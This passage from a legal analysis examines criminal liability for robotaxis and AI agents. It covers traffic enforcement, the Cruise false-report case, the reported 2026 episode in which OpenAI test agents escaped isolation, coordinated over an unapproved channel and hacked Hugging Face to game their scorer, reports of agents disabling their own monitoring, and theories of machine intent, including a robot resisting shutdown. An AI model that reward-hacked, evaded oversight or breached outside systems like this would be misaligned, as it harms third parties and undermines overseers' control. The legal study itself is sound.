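The analysis also mentions a little-noticed California crime that robotaxi companies can already commit. Robotaxi companies that carry paying passengers in the state are "charter-party carriers", like limousine firms, and the state's Public Utilities Commission regulates them. A carrier that breaks the statute governing such firms, or disobeys the commission's orders, commits a misdemeanour punishable by up to three months in jail, a fine of up to $5,000, or both. But the offence concerns the company's obligations as a carrier, and an illegal U-turn does not obviously breach any of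 them.

| | Ticket to a human driver | Notice of noncompliance | Penalty for obstruction (SB 1246) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to answer | The driver | The manufacturer | The company |
| Who decides the outcome | A traffic court | The DMV | A civil court, if a city or county sues |
| Money | A fine | None | Up to $10,000 |
| Effect on the right to drive | Points on one licence | Possible restriction or loss of the fleet's permit | None directly |
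| In force | Long established | 1 July 2026 | 1 July 2028 |

San Francisco is considering its own fee for cases where a self-driving car impedes an emergency response or causes a false emergency report. Connie Chan, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, told ABC7 San Francisco in July 2026 that she was working on this "cost recovery fee". Her office said the city attorney was drafting the legislation, which it hoped would take effect before the end of the year. Mayor Daniel Lurie was less critical of the companies and said there had been improvements over the previous two years.

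A cost recovery fee, unlike a penalty, reimburses the city for what the incident cost and does not depend on blame. The city could therefore easily apply it to short delays, which the state penalty leaves out. The fee would be small in those cases, because a fire engine that waits for three minutes costs the city very little in wages and fuel, while the harm from its late arrival falls mainly on the person whose house is on fire.

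### States that name someone to cite

Other states dealt with the missing driver before California did. For the purpose of judging compliance with traffic laws only, a 2017 Texas law treats the owner of a self-driving system as the vehicle's operator when the system is engaged, whether or not the owner is in the car. Texas police who saw an illegal U-turn could therefore cite the system's owner.

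Arizona reached a similar result by requiring companies to file a written statement with the state's transport department before running cars there without a human driver. In it, the company acknowledges, among other things, that it may receive a traffic citation if one of its cars breaks the law.

These rules are simpler than California's and let an ordinary court handle an ordinary ticket. Their weakness is that tickets were designed to make one driver more careful, while a company that runs thousands of cars can treat fines as a running cost. Waymo promptly paid its school bus tickets in Austin, but the violations continued. Carscoops' *64 Of Waymo's 83 Austin Tickets Came From One Parking Habit* (2026) gives another example in its title. A driver who got 64 tickets for the same thing would probably stop, but software repeats a mistake until somebody changes it.

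Texas has since moved towards California's approach. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that new regulations require companies to have a licence and an emergency response plan. California, which already had permits, has added a way for police to report individual violations. A state probably needs both permits and police reports, because police see the bad driving but only a regulator can require a company to change its software.

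### The Cruise case

The best-known criminal case against a robotaxi company in the United States concerned the company's report of a crash. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked but hit her. It stopped, then tried to pull over with her still underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

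Cruise had to report the crash to the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA. The report it filed the next day described the collision but left out the dragging, which its staff already knew about. In November 2024 federal prosecutors charged the company with making a false record to influence a federal investigation. Cruise admitted this and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years and then drop it if the company kept to the terms, so there was no conviction.

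Nobody prosecuted Cruise for the dragging itself. The software moved the car, apparently because it had misclassified the collision, and no employee had chosen to do so. But people who had watched the video decided what to write in the false report. The offence of false reporting requires the defendant to falsify a record knowingly and to intend to influence an investigation. Under the American rule of attribution, those people's state of mind could count as the company's.

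Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that the evidence did not show that staff set out to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership and bad judgement. Because Cruise later admitted the charge, no jury had to decide whether the firm was right.

California's regulator, the DMV, had less to prove when it suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the crash, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Under the current rules, the DMV can suspend a permit at once for misrepresentation about safety, and after 30 days' notice for information that is "incorrect or misleading". The second ground does not depend on what anybody at the company knew.

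The UK's information offences are crimes but need no proof of a guilty mind. If they had applied to Cruise, the dispute over whether its staff meant to mislead anyone would have mattered much less.

### Why wilful obstruction remains out of reach

If a driverless taxi blocks a fire engine in San Francisco, a police officer who sees it can now issue a notice, because California's Vehicle Code requires drivers to pull over to the right for a siren and stop clear of any intersection. No proof of intent is needed. But the officer cannot use a notice to allege wilful obstruction, because notices cover only the Vehicle Code and local traffic ordinances, and obstructing an officer is an offence under the Penal Code.

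Some Vehicle Code offences depend on the driver's state of mind. Reckless driving requires "willful or wanton disregard" for safety, and ignoring a police officer's lawful direction is an offence only if done wilfully. An officer could name one of these offences in a notice, but the company could reply that no violation took place because nobody had the required state of mind. The UK has a special rule on the mental element of traffic infractions that answers this argument, but California has no equivalent. The omission does little practical harm, since the DMV can restrict a dangerous fleet whatever the violation is called.

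The Texas and Arizona rules treat a company as the operator of a car, which settles who receives the citation but does not establish a state of mind. If the offence also requires wilfulness, a prosecutor still has to find a person who acted wilfully and a rule that attributes that person's wilfulness to the company.

The emergency duties could still change what prosecutors can prove. The strongest candidate for a charge of wilful obstruction is a remote assistant who knows that a car is blocking a fire engine and decides to leave it there. California now requires companies to have a person who can move the car on the line within 30 seconds. A firefighter who gets through and explains the problem gives a particular person the knowledge that the offence requires, and the call is probably recorded.

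The statute does not require a human to read geofencing messages, and the quickest way to meet the two-minute deadline is to let software pass them straight to the cars. If the software failed to do so, the company would have received an exact written warning about one street on one night, but possibly no one there would have known about it.

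## Could a developer be prosecuted when its AI agents hack another company?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. By its own account, OpenAI did not link the attack to its agents until a week after the attack ended. If employees had done the same thing on purpose, federal prosecutors would have had an ordinary hacking case, but because agents did it, prosecutors must first find a person who intended the intrusion.

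### The intrusions of 2026

To measure how well its models could attack software, OpenAI ran agents on isolated test machines, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Some of the agents got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot" and says "no human directed" the agents' actions.

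METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of the motive. METR, which evaluates AI models independently of their developers, sent two researchers to OpenAI, and a third came from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Many of these agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. It was also pointless, because OpenAI's scorer did not make the check they were trying to get round.

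A human hacker who breaks into a computer commits an offence whatever the reason. The reason for the intrusion matters here because it makes it less likely that anyone at OpenAI wanted it. The company had nothing to gain from agents that cheated on its own test.

OpenAI's staff had received warnings about less serious problems. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the unapproved message channel and others reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the employees on call decided the evaluation could continue. On 5 July a security team opened an investigation, repaired the affected system and let testing resume. OpenAI says the people leading that response did not realise how significant the messages between agents were. Nothing published so far shows that anyone expected an attack on an outside company.

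Other developers soon made similar admissions. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026), an Associated Press report, lists Anthropic, Meta and Google. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said its models had hacked three organisations during tests. According to *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a client alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, Anthropic blamed a "misconfiguration" that had left test machines online although the models had been told the machines were offline. Two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusions, which Anthropic found by reviewing its test records after OpenAI's announcement.

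### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, paragraph by paragraph

The main federal law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), section 1030 of title 18 of the U.S. Code. Most of its offences concern a "protected computer", which in practice means almost any computer connected to the internet.

| Paragraph | What it forbids | Words for the state of mind | Maximum prison term, first offence |
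|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(1) | Obtaining national security secrets by unauthorised access, then passing them on or keeping them | "knowingly" (access), "willfully" (passing on or keeping) | Ten years |
| (a)(2) | Obtaining information by unauthorised access | "intentionally" (access) | One year; five in aggravated cases, such as hacking for profit |
| (a)(3) | Unauthorised access to a non-public federal government computer | "intentionally" (access) | One year |
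| (a)(4) | Obtaining something of value by unauthorised access as part of a fraud | "knowingly and with intent to defraud" | Five years |
| (a)(5)(A) | Sending a program or command that damages a computer | "knowingly" (sending), "intentionally" (damage) | Ten years if it causes a listed harm, such as losses of $5,000, and up to life if it kills someone; otherwise one |
| (a)(5)(B) | Damage resulting from unauthorised access | "intentionally" (access), "recklessly" (damage) | Five years if it causes a listed harm; otherwise one |
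| (a)(5)(C) | Damage and loss resulting from unauthorised access | "intentionally" (access), nothing for the damage | One year |
| (a)(6) | Dealing in passwords | "knowingly and with intent to defraud" | One year |
| (a)(7) | Threatening computers or data to extort something | "with intent to extort" | Five years |

Paragraph (a)(2) is the closest match for the July attack. Sacharoff, in a William & Mary Law Review article on computer trespass, cites a finding that 47 per cent of criminal cases under the Act charge this simple form of trespass. The conduct element is easy to satisfy, because the agents entered Hugging Face's servers without permission and obtained private information.

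The damage offences in paragraph (a)(5) are less certain to apply. The Act defines damage as impairment to the "integrity or availability" of data or systems. Copying a file does not obviously impair either, but running unauthorised code on 41 servers probably does. Hugging Face's spending on investigating and repairing its systems counts separately, as "loss".

The obstacle to prosecution is the word "intentionally", which appears in every relevant paragraph. When Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in paragraph (a)(2) in 1986, the Senate committee explained that it wanted to punish deliberate intrusions, not mistaken or careless ones. Letting agents escape from a test looks like carelessness, perhaps serious carelessness.

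### Does "recklessly" help a prosecutor?

Cohen and her co-authors think paragraph (a)(5)(B) might apply. They argue that a company may be recklessly disregarding a known risk if it switches off safeguards, tells a powerful model to exploit software flaws and leaves it some connection to the outside world.

The statute's wording is a problem for that argument. The paragraph covers someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation and, as a result, "recklessly causes damage", so recklessness is enough for the damage but not for the access. A person who breaks into a warehouse and carelessly starts a fire with a cigarette has entered intentionally and caused damage recklessly. Someone who leaves a gate open, so that a bull wanders in, may be just as reckless about the damage but has not entered the warehouse.

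When the access is intentional, recklessness about the damage mainly raises the maximum sentence from one year to five. It does little to widen the offence, because paragraph (a)(5)(C) already covers an intruder who causes damage and loss without intending either or being reckless or negligent about them.

The two cases that the Ballard Spahr lawyers cite fit this reading. In *United States v Morris* (1991), a graduate student released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. He meant no harm, but he miscalculated how fast it would spread, and it crashed machines across the country. The appeals court upheld his conviction because he had intended the unauthorised access, and the prosecution did not have to prove that he intended the damage. In *Bowen v Porsche Cars* (2021), a civil case, the carmaker sent a remote software update that allegedly caused unintended damage to a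 customer's car. Porsche meant to access the car's system, whereas OpenAI's staff meant their agents to break into test machines, not into Hugging Face.

A prosecutor might try the doctrine of transferred intent, but it doesn't fit this case, because it requires a guilty intention and OpenAI was entitled to attack its own test machines. The doctrine applies when someone shoots at one person and hits another, which makes the shooter guilty of the shooting they did not plan. OpenAI's position is closer to that of someone at a shooting range whose bullet ricochets off the target, since that shooter intended no crime.

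The result would be different if someone had told the agents to copy Hugging Face's data. Section 2(b) of title 18, the federal version of innocent agency, punishes as a principal anyone who "willfully causes" a criminal act. An instruction to get a passing score by any means, including breaking into other people's computers, would probably also be enough, because it expresses a conditional intention to break in.

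### Who "accesses" the computer?

Before proving intent, a prosecutor has to show that a person or company did the accessing. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled on this point on 4 August 2026 in *Amazon v Perplexity*, a civil case. *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, sets out the facts. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser with an assistant that can shop for users. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products off Amazon's site, and a lower court had barred the assistant. The appeals court lifted the ban.

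The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and the judges held that this means a person. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes their description of Perplexity's assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The user accessed the site, because the user's browser, not Perplexity's servers, contacted Amazon.

This reasoning helped Perplexity, but it could hurt a developer that runs its own agents. OpenAI chose the task and started the agents, with no customer between it and Hugging Face, so if the agents were tools, OpenAI was the one using them. A court that accepted this would have settled the conduct element but would still need to find someone who intended the access. The Ninth Circuit also said that it was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and it relied partly on the rule of lenity, under which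 courts resolve doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. Both points would make it harder for a prosecutor to rely on the decision to broaden the CFAA.

### The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990

English law gives much the same result. Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform a function, intending to secure access to a program or data and knowing that the access is unauthorised. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. The intention need not concern any particular computer, so a developer who told its agents to break into whatever servers they could find would be guilty, but one who intended only a sealed test would not.

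The law firm Mishcon de Reya reached the same view two days after OpenAI's announcement. Its *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) finds no apparent intent to secure unauthorised access and suggests that the Act may not cover a developer that releases such a system recklessly or negligently.

Section 3, which carries up to ten years in prison, covers anyone who does an unauthorised act in relation to a computer and either intends to impair a computer's operation, access to data or the reliability of data, or is reckless about doing so. But the person must also know at the time that the act is unauthorised, so recklessness applies only to the consequences, as in the American Act. An employee who starts a test on the company's own machines does not know of any unauthorised act. Section 3 treats causing an act as doing it, so a prosecutor could rely on the agents' intrusion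 itself, but the employee does not know about that either.

Public nuisance partly fills the gap, because recklessness is enough for that offence and the serious harm it covers includes damage to property and serious inconvenience. An attack on one AI platform might not qualify, but one in which agents took down a payment system or a hospital's records might. A prosecutor could then charge whoever was reckless about the harm. If that person was a senior manager, the company could be guilty too.

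### What officials and former prosecutors have said

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Tucker reported on 24 September that the FBI had not publicly announced an investigation, and public reports up to early December mention no criminal charge over any of the intrusions.

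The FBI's director, Kash Patel, told a congressional hearing in September that the bureau needed to pursue people who create models "with the intention to commit a criminal act", and should not punish those who lawfully built something that a criminal later altered. That is a sensible use of limited resources, but the statute is broader. Liability under the CFAA depends on why someone accessed a computer, not why they built the tool, so a company that built a model for honest reasons could still violate it by using the model to break into a rival's network. Todd Blanche, the attorney general, went further than Patel, saying that the Justice Department would investigate anyone "associated with AI" who broke the criminal law.

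Former prosecutors disagree about how far that could go. Michael Zweiback, who once led the cybercrime section of the US attorney's office in Los Angeles, told Tucker that the Justice Department has statutes for a company that is "reckless in the way that it tests its AI agents". If an escaped agent did substantial damage, prosecutors would have to decide whether to make an example of the company. Kiran Raj, a former senior department official, thought it "a pretty big stretch" to say the companies had intended the hacks. Even if an agent acted intentionally, he said, it would be hard to attribute that intent to its developer.

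Raj has the stronger argument under the CFAA, since recklessness in testing does not satisfy any of its paragraphs. Zweiback's view would be stronger under another statute, or if evidence showed that someone knew about the access. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared a developer to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked. The comparison fits civil liability, or reckless endangerment if somebody gets hurt, better than computer trespass.

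Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, directs the attorney general to prioritise CFAA cases against anyone who "utilizes AI" to break into computers. That wording implies a person who uses AI for that purpose, and the order cannot change what the CFAA requires.

### The case for charging executives

Some critics want prosecutors to charge company executives. *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge*, a September 2026 opinion article in Common Dreams, asks whether executives would adopt stronger safety measures if they faced prosecution whenever one of their systems committed a cyberattack. Senator Josh Hawley, who opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach, called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

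There is a good argument for charging executives. Shareholders pay a company's fine, but executives would have to serve their own prison sentences. Executives also decide how much a company spends on containment and whether a test is worth its risks, and they can stop a test, which the nearest engineer might not be able to do.

But "whenever" would mean convicting executives regardless of their state of mind, which the CFAA does not allow. An executive would have to personally intend the access or wilfully cause it. The warnings of May and June went to an internal team and to employees on call, and nobody has shown that they reached any executive. An executive who never heard of the warnings may have run the company badly, but did not commit computer trespass by doing so.

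Prosecutions could also make companies less open. Much of what the public knows about the July attack comes from OpenAI's own report and from METR, whose researchers worked on OpenAI's premises. METR acknowledged that its findings might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and the prospect of a criminal trial would discourage them more. A law aimed at concealment would carry less of this risk. Cruise, the robotaxi company, for example, faced charges over its false report about a crash and not over the crash itself.

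### Why a second incident would be legally different

If another developer now ran a similar test and its agents hacked a stranger's network, Mishcon de Reya expects that the developer would find it harder to plead ignorance. It would have read about the July attack and would know which precautions OpenAI adopted afterwards, such as more isolated test machines and closer monitoring of the agents' reasoning. Knowing both the risk and the safeguards would make a charge of recklessness easier to support.

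That could decide a prosecution for public nuisance in England, or for reckless endangerment in the United States if the agents disabled a hospital's equipment. It would still not prove an intention to gain access under the CFAA or the Computer Misuse Act.

The developer's response to the warning could affect its liability. If it copies all of OpenAI's precautions and its agents still escape, it has a good defence to nearly every charge. If it keeps the old arrangement to save money, it has consciously taken a risk. If it reran the July test with the same model and the same flaws, an intrusion might be close to certain. An English jury could then find intention under *Woollin* if the developer realised this. The CFAA does not define "intentionally", so an American court would have to decide whether practical certainty was enough.

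The case for prosecution is clearest when a developer learns of an intrusion while it is happening. An employee who sees an agent inside another company's network and could stop it, but lets it continue to find out how far it gets, has chosen the rest of the intrusion. OpenAI is not known to have been in this position, since it started stopping its test runs on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

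A manager who disables an alarm to keep the developer out of that position would risk a finding of wilful blindness. Cohen and her co-authors advise companies to record, before each test, the risks they considered, the containment they relied on and who approved the test. This record supports a defence if the assessment was careful, but it is the prosecution's strongest evidence if the assessment predicted an escape and a manager approved the test anyway.

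The July incident was arguably not OpenAI's first. Its staff had already seen agents reach the internet without permission, and testing resumed when only part of the problem was known. But escaping a test is different from attacking another company, and awareness of one is only limited evidence of awareness of the other.

### California's civil suit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the attack. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and misleading people about its safety. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct.

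The suit is civil, so nobody can go to prison, and the state has to show only that its allegations are more likely true than not, rather than prove them beyond reasonable doubt. It also does not have to prove that anyone intended the hack.

To prove a public nuisance, California must show a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the whole community shares. In *People v ConAgra* (2017), a case about companies that promoted lead paint for homes, the state also had to prove that the companies helped create the hazard and actually knew about it. Such general knowledge of a danger does not prove intention in a hacking case. According to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026), Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards, and he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

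California may find the public element harder to prove. The July attack injured a handful of companies, and OpenAI can argue that the theft of a private firm's data is a matter for that firm. Bonta answers that the same practices could endanger critical infrastructure and the public. He also describes the attack as one of "80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

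The state also has a timing advantage over a criminal prosecutor. A prosecutor charging the July intrusion could use only what people at OpenAI knew while it was happening. Bonta is challenging practices that he says continue, so he can also rely on later discoveries, including OpenAI's October report that some of its internal agents had been able to switch off their own monitoring.

The claim of deception concerns what OpenAI told the public. Under California's consumer protection law, the state generally has to show that statements were likely to mislead people, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Alabama is looking into the same incident under its own consumer law, and its attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August (Kanchwala, 2026, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*).

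Hugging Face could also sue, because the CFAA lets victims claim compensation. But it would have to prove a violation of the Act, which again requires intentional access, and the Act bars claims for negligent software design. A claim for ordinary negligence would avoid both problems.

OpenAI says California has singled it out over a problem every major AI developer has found. It also says it has published detailed technical and independent reports since July. Those reports may help OpenAI against the charge of deception, but they are also likely to supply much of the state's evidence that the company knew about the danger.

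## Can the machine's own goals count as intent?

Nobody at OpenAI is known to have wanted an attack on Hugging Face, but the agents that carried it out were trying to learn how the test would score them. If a person had broken in for that reason, the intrusion would clearly be intentional. Some researchers argue that software can have intentions in much the same sense. On their view, whether a result is intended depends on the part it plays in a choice, and an investigator can examine that part without deciding whether the chooser is conscious.

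### Defining intent by its function

In 2022 Hal Ashton, an AI researcher, proposed a set of such definitions based mainly on English criminal law. An agent directly intends a result by an action if it meets four conditions:

- Free agency: the agent could have acted differently.
- Knowledge: it can observe the result or infer it.
- Foreseeable causality: by its own estimate, the action can cause the result.
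- Aim: it aims at the result or desires it.

As in the ordinary law of intention, the result need not be likely.

The fourth condition causes most of the difficulty, because "desire" is hardly clearer than "intend" when the agent is a program. Ashton therefore replaces "desire" with a condition that an investigator can test. An agent that chose action *a* aimed at result *x* if it would have chosen a different action in a world where *a* could not bring about *x*.

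Ashton builds the other kinds of intent on direct intent. Means-end intent covers any intermediate result that the agent causes because its aim requires it. Oblique intent covers side effects that, by the agent's own estimate, are almost certain to follow from the action or from achieving the aim, unless the agent is trying to prevent them. For example, a robot surgeon that operates on a patient who will otherwise certainly die does not obliquely intend the death, even if the operation will probably fail. An agent has ulterior intent when it is already committed to acting in a certain way if some condition arises, and would intend the result when it acted.

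Oblique intent resembles the *Woollin* rule on virtual certainty, but it covers a case that the American *Model Penal Code* handles badly. Suppose a man hides an unreliable bomb on an airliner to collect insurance on the plane. He lacks what the Code calls knowledge, because the bomb may not go off and the passengers' deaths are therefore not practically certain. But the deaths are practically certain if his plan works, which Ashton considers enough for oblique intent.

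These definitions matter most for offences like spoofing, where the intention makes the conduct wrong. A trading system that taught itself to make money might cancel nearly all its orders. The cancellations alone would not prove spoofing, because the system may have placed each order intending it to be filled. A normal cancellation rate would not rule out spoofing either, since the system might plan to cancel only in certain conditions. Ashton would ask whether the system treats a filled order as a failure. If it does, a regulator could stop it, even though nobody had written a cancellation rule like Coscia's.

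The definitions assume that a system has preferences and some model of cause and effect. Many systems that learn by trial and error have a training score, which is something like a preference, but never explicitly predict what their actions will do. Ashton suggests that a court might count the simulator in which the system trained as part of its model of the world. That seems hard to justify, because it is like treating a driver as knowing everything his instructor knew.

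### A causal test

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose a simpler test in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. An agent intended an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under a different action would have made that action just as good for the agent. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If Alice's car were going to burn anyway, he would still start the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

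An agent chose action *a* over action *a′* because it expected more value from *a*. It intended outcome *o* if it would have expected at least as much value from *a′* with *o* guaranteed as it did from *a*.

The full definition adds a rule for agents that act for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. It also fixes a problem in an earlier account by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, which allowed an agent to intend an outcome it did not believe it could influence.

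Under this test, agents intend the means as well as the end. If a coffee-making robot resists being switched off so that it can deliver the coffee, it intends to stay on, even if nobody programmed it to value its own survival.

### Why did the car stop?

Ward and colleagues' test can distinguish between three driverless taxis that have all stopped across a narrow street in front of a fire engine. Suppose each taxi's software gives every possible manoeuvre a score out of ten and picks the highest-scoring one. The scores in this example are invented.

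| Role of the delay | What the software scores | Stopping across the street | Best alternative | Same alternative if the engine were delayed anyway | Is the delay intended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side effect | Avoiding a collision | 10 | Reversing into a driveway, with some risk of scraping a wall: 7 | 7 | No |
| Means | Finishing a three-point turn quickly | 10 | Leaving a gap, which lets traffic past and slows the turn: 4 | 10 | Yes |
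| Goal | Delaying fire engines | 10 | Pulling over: 0 | 10 | Yes |

All three cases would look the same to a firefighter. The goal case is the easiest legally, because somebody must have trained the car to delay fire engines, and that person is guilty in the ordinary way. The means case is more troubling. A car could learn that other traffic waits for a vehicle stopped across the road, without anyone at the company noticing.

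In the side-effect case, however, this test does not match the law on obstructing the police. Cox opened the door of a police van to ask where his friend was going, and would have done so even if the van had already been stuck. Ward and colleagues' test therefore implies that he did not intend to delay it, but the High Court held that he did. Ashton's oblique intent fits the court's decision better. Under that definition, the taxi in the first row intended the delay if its software estimated that the engine almost certainly could not get past. If the software registered only a siren and an obstacle, the taxi did not intend the delay.

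A court that wanted a functional definition would therefore have to choose one that fitted the offence.

### The bot that bought Ecstasy

The Random Darknet Shopper is a real case of a forbidden act with no guilty mind behind it. This Swiss art project used a program that made one random purchase a week from an online black market. The program bought Ecstasy, fake designer jeans, a baseball cap with a hidden camera and a set of fire-brigade master keys.

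Lagioia and Sartor (2019), in *AI Systems Under Criminal Law*, think the bot clearly carried out the purchase. They treat the conduct element as an external event that requires no thought and that even a person having a seizure can bring about. This is a broad notion of an act, and the *Model Penal Code*, for example, excludes convulsions.

But the bot had no culpable state of mind. It chose items at random and would have been just as likely to buy the packet if it had contained aspirin, so by Ashton's test it did not aim at drugs. The artists were more exposed to liability, because they had set no limits on what the bot could buy and had sent it to a market where illegal goods were common. Lagioia and Sartor note that this could amount to recklessness, but that buying illegal drugs requires intent. The prosecutor dropped the case because of the project's artistic purpose and did not have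 to settle the point.

They then vary the facts. If the artists had meant the bot to buy drugs, it would have been their innocent agent. If the artists had planned a drug purchase and the bot had also bought weapons, they might be liable for the weapons as a natural and probable consequence, though English law has moved away from such rules since *R v Jogee* (2016). In the hardest case, the bot itself forms a plan to buy drugs that nobody intended or recklessly risked. The bot then meets both elements of the offence, but nobody is guilty unless the law makes the bot a person.

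To explain how a bot could form such a plan, Lagioia and Sartor use the belief-desire-intention model, a design for software agents based on the work of the philosopher Michael Bratman. A program built this way stores information about the world, a list of goals and a library of plans, and its intention is the plan it has selected. If someone tells such a bot to find the cheapest copy of a song within 15 minutes, it ends the search with a belief about which seller is cheapest and an intention to buy from that seller. This account fits programs that store beliefs, goals and plans separately, but the language models behind today's leading agents have no separate store of intentions.

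Even when nobody can be convicted, it is useful to distinguish harm a machine causes by mistake from harm it causes in pursuit of a goal. A medical robot might give a patient a fatal drug because it had no record of an allergy, or because it used its record of the allergy to end an expensive treatment. Better records would fix the first problem, but the second requires changing the robot's goals, and Lagioia and Sartor argue that the law should also respond to the two cases differently.

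### Risky agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that the law should not depend on finding the machine's own goals. They say present AI programs have no intentions in the human sense, so a rule requiring intent could let the people who use them escape liability. They propose that the law presume an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. Where an offence or civil claim requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness, they would ask instead whether the people who designed, maintained and deployed the program acted reasonably.

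A court that applied this approach to the fire engine case would ignore the scores. It would presume that the car intended any foreseeable delay and ask whether the company had taken reasonable care over how its cars respond to sirens in narrow streets.

Ayres and Balkin base their argument on why the law uses subjective tests. In *Counterman v Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must show that a person accused of making threats had some awareness of how others would take them, because people might otherwise censor themselves for fear of prosecution. Ayres and Balkin argue that this reason doesn't apply to a program, which has no liberty to protect and cannot be frightened into silence. They also think people should not be able to lower their duty of care by replacing a human agent with software.

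Their worked examples are defamation and copyright, where the argument is much stronger than in criminal law. The defendant in a criminal trial would still be a person or company, and a person can go to prison, so the concern for liberty applies again. The point about replacing human agents is also weaker than it seems. Under a reasonableness test, a firm whose software sent investors false figures could be guilty because its engineers had been careless, but carelessness would not be enough to convict a firm whose human salesperson sent them.

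### Convicting the system

A prosecutor could use a finding of machine intent either to convict the system itself or to supply the intent missing from a case against a person or company.

Hallevy sees no reason to exempt an AI system from criminal liability if it meets every element of an offence. Abbott and Sarch also discuss a narrower proposal by Ying Hu, who would hold robots criminally liable only if they make morally significant decisions, can communicate those decisions to humans, and may act without immediate supervision.

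Lagioia and Sartor use a comparison to psychopaths to answer the usual objection that blame is meaningless for a thing with no moral understanding. Courts generally convict people who understand the rules and penalties but feel no moral reason to obey, so, they argue, a system that could take rules and penalties into account might be open to blame too. They do not recommend punishing AI systems at present.

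Abbott and Sarch think the idea of punishing AI is coherent, but they do not support it. They believe it might deter harmful conduct and express society's condemnation, but could also confuse people about what guilt means, hurt innocent people connected with the system, and gradually lead to legal rights for machines. They conclude that modest changes to the criminal law for humans, perhaps with wider civil liability, would achieve much the same with fewer drawbacks.

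A blunter objection is that punishing a machine would be pointless. In a prize-winning essay on the website of the barristers' chambers 6KBW, Nicole Chan points out that a fine would fall on the program's owner, that nobody can imprison software, and that rewriting a faulty program is far more efficient than teaching it to understand punishment. Lagioia and Sartor imagine sanctions that might influence a self-interested system, such as fines from its own fund or exclusion from a market it values. They argue that compensation alone is too weak, because a system could still profit from fraud if it had to pay only the victims who found out. And if a nurse stopped the medical robot just before it gave a lethal dose, there would be no injury to compensate.

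Those are good reasons to penalise somebody, but not the software, because a fine influences a system only if its developers have made it responsive to fines, and developers who can do that can usually train it not to commit fraud. A court would also have to identify the defendant. For the attack on Hugging Face, that could be one agent, which may have stopped running when its task ended; all the agents that took part; or the model underneath them, which might also be answering harmless questions for other users.

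### Legal personality

To be a defendant, a system would need legal personality. The Law Commission sets out the arguments for and against granting it, but does not recommend it. Personality could close liability gaps, encourage innovation by separating developers from their systems' debts, and give the systems a reason to behave safely. But developers could use the systems as "liability shields", and a judgment against a system would mean little unless it had its own money. Possible tests for which systems qualify include autonomy, awareness and intentionality, so a functional definition of intent could be relevant. In 2025 the Commission thought it unclear whether any system was advanced enough. Systems have improved a great deal since, but developers could still use them as shields however capable they are.

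Shruti Rajagopalan raises a historical objection to making AI agents legal persons, in an abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). She argues that non-human legal persons, from Roman associations to companies, Hindu idols and rivers, have always acted through human officeholders, whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. But an AI agent acts for itself, and there may be no identifiable human who answers for it, which making it a legal person would not change.

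### Lending the system's intent to a person or company

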